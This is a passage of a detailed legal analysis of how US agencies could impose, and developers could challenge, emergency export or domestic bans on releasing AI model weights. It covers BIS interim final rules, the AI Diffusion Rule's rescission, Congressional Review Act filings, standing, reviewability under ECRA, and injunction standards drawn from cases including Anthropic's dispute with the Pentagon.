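The best available figures come from a 2012 GAO study, which found that agencies issued 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules without a proposal. GAO also looked at a sample of 123 major rules issued this way. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but had not responded to the comments in about a third of those cases. When they did respond, they often improved the rule. GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to respond, but the office said it saw no need for guidance. The Congressional Research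 Service was still using the study's figures in 2025, which suggests that nobody has repeated the count.

In 1995, the Administrative Conference recommended that agencies relying on urgency take comments after issuing a rule and respond to the significant ones. It suggested that courts should then generally not cancel the confirmed rule just because the original claim of good cause was weak, which is close to the result in *Little Sisters*. In December 2024, it urged agencies to look for ways to hear from the public even when they have good cause, before issuing the rule if there is time and afterwards if not. The recommendations are not binding.

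### The 2020 rule on geospatial software

BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) is an interim final rule that Commerce used for AI. It covered software for training a neural network to find objects such as vehicles and houses in geospatial imagery, if the software had four listed features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada. An official signed the rule on December 17, 2019, and it took effect on publication on January 6, 2020. BIS accepted comments until March 6.

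BIS said the government wanted the controls in force immediately but also wanted to give the public "an opportunity to comment on the control of new items". It cited ECRA's exemption from Section 553 and made no finding of good cause. It promised to address the comments through rulemaking only "if appropriate". The rule did not count as significant, so it did not need OIRA review.

BIS placed the software in the 0Y521 holding category and did not mention ECRA's emerging-technology section, which requires public comment. This supports the view that BIS can use its general power instead of that section, although no court tested that choice.

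The classification was due to expire after a year. BIS used a second interim final rule to extend it to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). A developer could fairly cite this extension in response to the argument that the example rule is defensible because it lasts only 180 days.

### Interim rules on chips and listed companies

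BIS has since issued its main controls on advanced chips as interim final rules, one in 2022 and two in 2023. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) records that BIS chose the form partly to stop customers stockpiling chips before the controls applied. Under ECRA, BIS did not have to prove that customers would stockpile, whereas an agency claiming good cause would have to. In April 2024, BIS announced another interim final rule revising the two from 2023 (BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024)).

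BIS can also suspend a rule, and extend the suspension, without first seeking public comments. In September 2025, it issued an interim final rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

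### The AI Diffusion Rule and ECCN 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the only export control entry for model weights. The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule also introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration.

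A developer needed a licence to send those weights to any country, with an exception for companies headquartered in countries on a trusted list. The entry also covered weights produced abroad with certain chips subject to US export controls. BIS told cloud companies to check whether some customers with foreign parents planned to send newly trained weights out of the United States.

BIS excluded open weights because it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. An agency issuing the export version of the example rule would have to reverse that judgment and explain what had changed.

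The procedure was gentler than in 2020. The rule took effect on January 13, two days before publication, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, or with some security requirements for data centres until January 2026. May 15 was also the deadline for comments. BIS said it had delayed compliance so that companies could study the rule and comment before it bound them. It had also spent the previous year consulting the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. But, as in 2020, it took the position that ECRA allowed it to impose the changes "without prior notice and comment".

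This was a reasonable compromise for chips and closed weights, because companies had four months to object and BIS could have changed the rule before anyone had to comply. The same delay would defeat a ban on releasing open weights, because a developer could lawfully publish them before the compliance date.

### The rescission took 18 months

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The rule, including ECCN 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 19, 2026, though many accounts treat it as gone from the day of the announcement.

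The web version of Commerce's press release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)). Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code until that process was finished. In late February, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the framework (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026)). The rule that eventually removed the entry had a different title and tracking number.

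An agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release, so a company that sent covered weights abroad without a required licence in March 2026 was still breaking the regulation, even though the regulator had promised not to enforce it. A later administration could in principle have reconsidered that promise, although a company that had relied on it would have had a strong defence. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

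The scope of the promise was also unclear. More than a year after the announcement, BIS had to explain in guidance that companies still needed licences for advanced chips going to businesses headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. That requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise did not cover it, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

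BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that also restricted overseas data centres serving Chinese companies, formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS wrote that nobody had ever enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts of it, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. BIS is accepting comments on the interim final rule until January 19, 2027, and a developer could use them to discuss controls on weights. But BIS has not proposed a new control on weights in the rule, so this comment period could hardly serve as the notice for a ban on open releases.

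BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing remote computing power was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the November rule, BIS narrowed that position without first proposing the change. It set the effective date three days after filing the rule, but data centres already providing the restricted service have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) also announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

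### What an agency still owes Congress

ECRA does not exempt BIS from the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send both houses of Congress and GAO a copy of it, a short general statement about it, and its proposed effective date. This applies to all rules, major or not, including interim final rules.

OIRA decides which rules are major and therefore subject to the 60-day wait. A rule qualifies if it would have an annual effect of $100 million or more on the economy, or if it would significantly harm competition, investment, innovation or US companies' ability to compete with foreign ones. The example rule could easily qualify on the last ground, because it would stop US developers from releasing models while Chinese developers continued to do so.

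The agency can avoid the wait only if the President issues an order and reports it to Congress in writing, or if the agency finds good cause on the same three grounds as under the APA and briefly states its reasons in the rule.

A weak finding would carry much less legal risk under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) than under the APA, because the CRA bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts read this as barring suits even when an agency never sent the rule to Congress.

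Congress enforces the Act itself. It can cancel a rule with a joint resolution, which for a limited period needs only a simple majority in the Senate because it cannot be filibustered. A President who wanted the rule would presumably veto the resolution. But if it becomes law, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress later authorizes it. A badly drafted emergency ban could therefore prevent the agency from issuing a permanent one. Rules submitted near the end of a session also get a new review period in the next session, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 could review a rule issued this month.

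If an agency fails to submit a rule to Congress, Congress can use the fast procedure to cancel it years later. In 2018, Congress did this to a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans, after GAO found that the bulletin was a rule the bureau should have submitted.

### GAO's decision on the press release

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce's press release about the AI Diffusion Rule was also a rule. GAO assessed two parts of the press release separately in decision B-337935, issued on May 12, 2026. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce still had to carry it out. But the promise not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone and took effect immediately, so GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress first.

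Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited earlier decisions in which GAO had treated changes in enforcement as internal procedure, including one about a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO replied that the earlier policies had left people's legal duties unchanged, whereas Commerce was acting as if a whole set of licence requirements no longer existed. Commerce had also weakened its case by predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

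GAO is persuasive about the practical effect, but its distinction is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force, just as the immigration laws had. The better ground for the decision is that Commerce refused to apply the rule to anyone, while the Justice Department was deciding how strictly to apply existing law.

The decision could not revive enforcement, because GAO has no power to cancel an agency's policy. It matters more for an agency that wants to act even faster than an interim final rule allows. If Commerce announced in a press release that it would treat any open release above 10^26 operations as an export violation, GAO would probably call the announcement a rule. The Act would still not cover a letter to one developer about one model.

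### What the example rule would have to file

The table assumes that OIRA classes the rule as both significant and major.

| When | What the agency files | Which version |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | The draft rule, to OIRA for review | Both |
| Before publication | Notice and reasons, to one Senate and one House committee | Export |
| In the rule itself | A finding of good cause to avoid the 60-day wait, unless the President waives it by executive order | Both |
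| In the rule itself | Findings of good cause to skip comments and the 30-day wait | Domestic |
| Before the rule takes effect | A copy, a short statement and the effective date, to the House, the Senate and GAO | Both |
| By day 180 | The same filings again, if the agency wants to renew the ban | Both |

An agency could prepare all of this within six days if the White House cooperated. GAO would then have 15 days to report on a major rule to the relevant committees, but the rule would not have to wait for that report.

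The greater danger is the gap between filing and publication. BIS filed the November rule for public inspection on a Monday, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on Thursday. A developer with finished weights could read the filed copy and lawfully upload the weights during those three days. The example rule also takes effect on publication, so it has the same flaw. The agency could fix this by making the rule effective on filing, which federal law generally treats as sufficient notice to the people a document affects. The AI Diffusion Rule offers some precedent because its effective date was two days before publication, but nobody had to comply with it for another four months.

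## Who can sue, and how fast a court can stop a rule

A developer that wants to release a finished model on time gains almost nothing from a judgment issued after the 180-day ban ends. The statute the agency used largely determines how quickly the developer can get a ruling and what a judge can order.

### Suing over the domestic version

A developer can challenge the domestic version of the example rule in an ordinary APA suit. The suit must challenge final agency action, which means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. The example rule qualifies as soon as it takes effect, because it binds developers even while the agency is collecting comments.

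The developer doesn't have to break the rule before suing. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug makers challenged a labelling rule before the government had enforced it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because the companies otherwise had to choose between expensive label changes and the risk of prosecution. A developer deciding whether to upload its weights faces much the same choice.

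The developer also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the rule causes and a court order could fix. A company that the rule bars from publishing its own model can easily show this.

Standing is harder to establish for people who want to use the weights than for developers. Suppose a start-up has built a medical product around a model whose developer has announced a release in six days. The rule does not regulate the start-up, so its injury depends on what the developer would do without the rule. The announced date makes that connection fairly clear. A researcher who only hopes that somebody will release a useful model this year would probably lack standing.

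*Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) helps the start-up argue that it has standing. The Supreme Court held that fuel producers had standing to challenge the federal approval of California's rules for car makers, because rules that push car makers towards electric vehicles predictably reduce fuel sales. The start-up would also have to show that its interests are arguably among those the agency's statute protects, but courts apply that test generously.

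### The case about files for 3D-printed guns

ECRA removes APA review of a rule issued as an export control. The closest precedent concerns another kind of file that people can keep copying indefinitely once it is online.

Defense Distributed, a company, wanted to publish files for making guns on a 3D printer. The State Department controlled the files through the US Munitions List and argued in court that they could help assassins, terrorists and embargoed countries. A trial court refused to suspend the restriction, the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2016, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But in April 2018 the department settled with the company and agreed to start a rulemaking that would take the files off the list.

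On May 24, 2018, State proposed to remove most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from the list, along with the files for printing them, and Commerce proposed to regulate them under the EAR. The comment period drew about 3,000 comments, few of them about printed guns, and ended on July 9, before the government disclosed the settlement. After the settlement became public, more than 106,000 emails arrived.

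The agencies issued final rules on January 23, 2020. Commerce's rule included a provision it had not proposed, section 734.7(c) of the EAR, which kept the gun files under export control even if someone posted them online.

Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued that day, challenging both rules under the APA. They argued that loopholes in the new system would let the files spread. The district court in Washington state thought the plaintiffs would probably win, mainly because Commerce had added section 734.7(c) without giving the public a chance to comment. But the court enjoined only State's rule, and only as it applied to the gun files, so those files stayed on the Munitions List.

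In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to cancel the injunction and order the lower court to dismiss the case. Judge Nelson's opinion in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) held that courts could review neither rule.

The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the "designation" of items as defence articles. The states challenging State's rule argued that removing an item from the list is not a designation. Nelson replied that presidents had always removed items, although Congress had never separately given them the power to do so. The power to "designate" therefore had to include removal, and the word had to mean the same thing in the clause that bars review.

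The question of reviewing Commerce's rule was simpler because ECRA bars APA review. The district court had thought it could consider the rule because the two agencies acted together. Nelson answered that Commerce had still acted under ECRA. He added that the APA contains the government's general consent to such suits, and that without it sovereign immunity (the principle that nobody can sue the government unless it agrees) bars them. Congress had therefore made Commerce's decisions under ECRA "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

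Judge Robert Whaley dissented, mostly over State's rule. He thought Congress might have treated designations and removals as separate powers, and that courts should resolve such doubts in favour of review. He also thought the secret settlement made State's explanation hard to believe. He agreed with the majority on Commerce's rule, so no judge on the panel thought a court could review that rule under the APA.

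Those states wanted tighter controls, but the same bar on review applies to a developer who wants looser ones. The case is especially discouraging for a developer because Commerce had made a controversial late change without public comment, which is a standard reason for a court to set a rule aside.

A developer could argue that the states brought only APA claims, so Nelson's remarks on immunity need not cover other kinds of suit. Under an older doctrine, immunity does not protect an official who acts unconstitutionally or without legal power, because that official is not acting for the government. Since 2021, the D.C. Circuit has heard claims that Commerce acted without legal power, so a developer in San Francisco would again do better to sue in Washington, D.C.

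### Constitutional and ultra vires claims

ECRA removes only APA review, and courts don't read a statute as blocking constitutional claims unless it clearly says so. A developer would argue that requiring a licence to publish weights is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. Courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, but none has settled whether weights are speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision isn't binding. The analogy is also imperfect, because people can read source code but can't read billions of weights in the same way.

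A developer cannot get around ECRA by presenting every statutory complaint as a constitutional claim. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds their authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

The other route is an ultra vires claim, for which the main precedent is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). A labour statute barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board combined the two groups without a vote, and the Supreme Court let the professionals sue even though the statute did not provide for such a suit.

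Courts have kept that exception very small. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit applied it twice to ECRA. FedEx had challenged Commerce's position that the company could be liable for unknowingly helping a customer break export rules. It argued that courts should apply a less demanding test where Congress has removed only APA review. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, rejected this because it would have restored the review that Congress took away. The agency must have "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", so an ordinary mistake about what a statute means is not enough.

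Eleven days later the same court ruled against a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on the Entity List over forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that Commerce could not list it on that ground, because ECRA tells Commerce to list foreign parties that threaten certain security interests, and human rights are not among them. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) pointed to a catch-all clause that lets Commerce take any other action "necessary to carry out" the statute, which elsewhere names human rights as a goal of export controls. The company also relied on standard rules of interpretation, such as the rule that a specific clause controls a general one. Katsas wrote that such rules can settle a close case but cannot produce the clear prohibition that an ultra vires claim needs. He also gave the government extra deference because the case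 involved foreign policy and national security.

The Supreme Court was similarly strict in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a local landowner, Fasken, objected to a licence for storing nuclear waste but had not become parties to the licensing proceeding, so the usual statute did not let them sue. They argued instead that the licence was ultra vires. The Court warned that such claims could easily become a way around the limits Congress sets on review. It called them a "Hail Mary pass", a phrase from a 2009 D.C. Circuit opinion that refers to a desperate long throw in American football, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*.

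For the export version of the example rule, a developer could point to four limits that BIS might have broken:

- The comment period in section 4817. The government's claim that an interim control can come first only has to be arguable for it to win.
- The ban on using section 4817 against technology covered by IEEPA's exception for informational materials. This is a specific prohibition of the kind in *Leedom*, and it is probably the developer's best argument. Its weakness is that no court has decided whether weights are informational materials.
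- The duty to notify two congressional committees. It is clear, but courts tend to treat reporting duties as a tool for Congress rather than a right of private parties.
- The exclusion of published material in the EAR. This is BIS's own regulation, and Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation can ever support an ultra vires claim.

BIS can avoid the first two by relying on its general power instead of section 4817. An ultra vires claim against a carefully drafted export rule would therefore probably fail, even if a court would have found the rule unlawful under ordinary review.

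### Publishing first and defending the case afterwards

A developer could ignore the rule, upload the weights and, when the government seeks a penalty, argue that the rule is invalid. A court would hear that argument, but the developer would risk criminal and civil liability. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, which the government could easily prove against a company that had read the ban and published anyway. Civil liability for some violations doesn't require any knowledge.

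These disputes usually end in settlement, as FedEx's did. BIS accused FedEx of six violations in 2011 and 53 more in 2017. FedEx settled for $370,000 and then $500,000, giving up its right to court review both times. It sued over the legal standard only after both settlements, and lost.

Millett's decision also matters to companies that work with a developer, because it upheld liability for anyone who causes or aids a violation, even unknowingly. A site that hosts the weights could face a civil penalty too, so the developer might struggle to find one willing to accept the upload.

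A challenger would be in an even worse position if the State Department had put the weights on the Munitions List, because courts have refused to reconsider listings even when a criminal defendant objected.

### The Legion suit and mootness

A customer filed the only known suit over the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23, while the models were still offline. The company relied on Anthropic's models, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party, and when asked about the suit it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

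MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argued that giving someone access to a hosted model does not release the underlying technology, and that the model and its outputs are informational materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

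Legion had stronger standing than a typical customer because it had a contract and lost access the day Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The government could have replied that Anthropic, not Commerce, chose to cut off American customers, but the cutoff was a predictable response to an order covering every foreign user. Legion's APA claim was much weaker because ECRA appears to bar it, so Legion would probably have needed to win under the ultra vires standard.

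Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the controls and access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but the suit ended without a ruling on that question.

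Legion chose to end the case, but a judge might have dismissed it as moot anyway. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot once the challenged measure is gone and an order would no longer help the plaintiff. A claim for damages can sometimes keep a case from becoming moot, but the APA does not provide for damages, and a company generally cannot recover profits lost because of an unlawful rule.

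A developer might use two exceptions. Under one, if the government stops voluntarily, it has to show that it is not reasonably likely to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List after he sued. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Legion could have made a similar argument, since Commerce had withdrawn its order without conceding that it lacked the power to issue it.

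The exception for voluntary withdrawal helps less when a measure expires on its own. President Trump's second travel ban, issued in March 2017, suspended entry from six countries for 90 days. Lower courts blocked it and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the suspension ended before argument. The Court declared the dispute moot and vacated the appeals court's judgment. The example rule lapses after 180 days, so a developer that had won in the lower courts could lose its judgment the same way.

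The other exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The measure must end too soon for a court to finish reviewing it, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. A 180-day rule is short enough. A large developer that plans another open release next year could meet the second condition, particularly if the agency has said it may renew the ban, but the medical start-up might not.

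Even an expedited case can outlast the example rule. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 9, 2026, to review the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a supply-chain risk. The court refused on April 8 to suspend the decision, agreed to expedite the case, and heard argument on May 19. It ruled against the company on September 25, 200 days after the filing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a parallel case that Anthropic filed in California the same day, a trial judge ruled for the company on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). A developer that needs help within a few weeks is therefore better off focusing on an early order from a trial judge.

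### Orders that can stop or cancel a rule

| Order | What it does | Usual speed | Available against the export version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Blocks enforcement, usually for up to 14 days, with a possible extension | Hours or days | Yes, on a constitutional or ultra vires claim |
| Preliminary injunction | Blocks enforcement until the court decides the case | Weeks | Yes, on the same claims |
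| Stay under section 705 of the APA | Suspends the rule itself until the court decides the case | Weeks | No |
| Vacatur under section 706 | Cancels the rule | Months | No |
| Remand without vacatur | Leaves the rule in force while the agency corrects it | Months | No |

Courts use roughly the same test for the first three. They ask whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the order would affect the government, and whether it would serve the public interest.

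The type of court order matters less than usual for model weights, because even a restraining order that blocks the rule for one afternoon gives the developer time to publish. The government would then gain nothing by winning the rest of the case. Its lawyers would therefore ask an appeals court to intervene immediately. A careful judge who thought the rule unlawful could also delay the effect of their own order for a few days, as Judge Sorokin did with his ruling on visa fees.

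After a full review, a court that finds a rule unlawful normally vacates it, but the D.C. Circuit sometimes leaves a defective rule in place while the agency fixes it. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), it considers how serious the defect is and how much disruption vacatur would cause. Skipping public comment without a valid excuse is a serious defect, and courts usually vacate for it. The agency could argue strongly that vacatur would be disruptive, because taking comments later would be useless if the developer had already released the weights. The developer would reply that leaving the rule in place gives the agency the full 180 days even though the court found the rule unlawful.

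### Relief for everyone after *Trump v. CASA*

In June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about the President's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who are not part of a lawsuit. It held that an injunction should go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if that sometimes helps other people too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026), courts issued nationwide injunctions in 34 cases in roughly the five months before the decision and in 16 new cases in the year after it.

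The Supreme Court expressly did not address APA remedies in *CASA*. Justice Gorsuch has doubted that the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful action lets a judge cancel a rule for everybody, while Justice Kavanaugh has defended the practice. Lower courts have mostly continued it. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief Available* (2026) describes one such decision, and the Congressional Research Service found that several courts had refused to extend *CASA* to stays and vacatur under the APA. The Supreme Court had not resolved the disagreement by July 2026, when the Service published that finding, so a single judge can probably still suspend the domestic version of the rule for every developer.

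For the export version, however, ECRA removes stays and vacatur along with the rest of APA review. That leaves injunctions, which *CASA* limits to the parties who sue, so if one developer wins, BIS can keep enforcing the rule against the others until they sue too. A class action would be a poor substitute because a class must have so many members that joining them individually is impractical, and few developers train models above 10^26 operations.

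This limit protects the government less than it appears to, because once an injunction lets one developer publish, anyone in the world can download the model. An order that protected only the start-up would be pointless, since the rule doesn't forbid the start-up from doing anything. To give the start-up complete relief, the judge would have to let the developer publish.

### Weighing a delayed release against a permanent one

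In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote the decision about an early injunction as a formula. A judge should grant one if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will eventually win, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants the injunction. Judges rarely use numbers, but the formula makes the government's advantage easy to see. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the example rule is unlawful. The formula still favours leaving it in force if a wrongful release would do more than four times as much harm as a wrongful delay. For a model that can break into hospital networks, the government could plausibly say the ratio is far higher.

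The Fifth Circuit accepted this kind of argument in the Defense Distributed case in 2016. Two of the three judges reasoned that if the company published its gun files now and later lost, the files would stay online essentially forever, whereas if it had to wait and later won, it could publish then. They refused an injunction on this ground without deciding whether the restriction violated the First Amendment. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the majority had not properly considered the company's free speech claim.

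The D.C. Circuit also sided with the government, though on different facts, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (April 2026). The judges accepted that some of Anthropic's financial losses would be irreparable because the company could not recover them even if it won. They still refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI supplier during a conflict. A developer challenging limits on releasing model weights could point out that letting it publish its own software would not force the military to buy anything.

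A developer has several better answers, the most practical of which is that delay would hurt its position in the market. A model can be among the best available in June and ordinary by December, so a release delayed by 180 days may have lost most of its value. Other companies will have built products on a rival's weights, perhaps a Chinese developer's, and may not switch back. Legion similarly told the court that a company cannot regain competitive ground it loses during a suspension. This harm is serious but mostly financial, and courts tend to give financial harm less weight than physical danger.

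Courts treat lost speech as a more serious harm. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a plurality of the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit largely discounted Anthropic's speech argument because the company had not shown that the Pentagon had deterred it from speaking. If model weights are speech, a developer under the example rule would have a much stronger case for irreparable harm, because the rule directly forbids publication.

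The developer could also cite the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971). Newspapers wanted to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, which nobody could have recalled once it was out. The Supreme Court refused to stop them because the government had not met its heavy burden of proof, and it ruled about two weeks after a judge first restrained the *Times*. If irreversibility were always decisive, the government could block almost any publication for as long as a lawsuit lasted. The government would answer that people could use weights to carry out an attack, which is a different kind of harm from embarrassing officials or revealing a source.

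That answer depends on evidence about the particular model. A judge would very likely leave the ban in place during the case for the model that broke into the test networks. For another developer's model that merely exceeds 10^26 operations, the government may have no test results, and then H(defendant) is mostly speculation. Section 705 allows a stay only "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury", so a judge could suspend the domestic version for models that nobody has shown to be dangerous and leave it in force for the one that failed the test.

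The developer of the dangerous model would probably do better to focus less on a stay and more on getting a very fast final decision. Federal rules let a trial judge combine the preliminary injunction hearing with the trial, and a dispute about whether an agency had good cause to skip public comment depends mainly on existing documents, so a judge could decide it in a month or two. If the developer won, the government would still seek a stay while it appealed, using the same argument about irreversibility, and the appeal could easily take up the rest of the 180 days.

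## Whether the agency's reasons and procedure hold up

A judge making a final decision on the domestic version of the example rule would review the agency's reasoning as well as its justification for skipping public comment. The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". For the rule to survive, the agency has to show that it considered the problem sensibly, relied on evidence it had at the time, and gave its real reasons.

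### How courts judge an agency's reasons

The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency never explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Under the Court's test, an agency acts arbitrarily if it does any of the following:

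- It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- It gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had.
- It reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion or the product of expertise.

An agency that writes a rule in six days is most likely to fail by overlooking something important, such as a comparable model that anyone can already download. But it does not need perfect evidence. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's decision to loosen limits on media ownership, although the agency had little data on how the change would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Court said the APA does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies.

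Courts normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it acted and the reasons it gave then. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a decision upholding the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026), the trial judge had defended the listing with reasons the Pentagon had never given. An agency with alarming test results in its files could lose the same way if it did not explain in the rule why those results justified a ban.

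The reasons also have to be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court thought the evidence could support asking the question, but sent the decision back because Ross's explanation was "contrived". It also said that an official may have unstated reasons as well as the stated one. An agency that honestly fears cyberattacks can therefore ban a release even if some officials also dislike the developer.

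Courts defer most to agencies on technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about long-term storage of nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved a railway in Utah, mainly to carry crude oil, and the D.C. Circuit had faulted the board for not fully studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed and called for "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail.

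*Seven County* would help an agency defend a prediction that a model's release would make serious attacks much more common. But the case concerned an environmental law that only requires agencies to study the effects of their decisions, and a court may defer less when an agency relies on a thin study to forbid a publication. The deference in *Seven County* also covers only facts and predictions, not the agency's reading of its statute.

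### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied these rules to a rushed national security decision about an AI company. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

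That Friday, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Lin interpreted this as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

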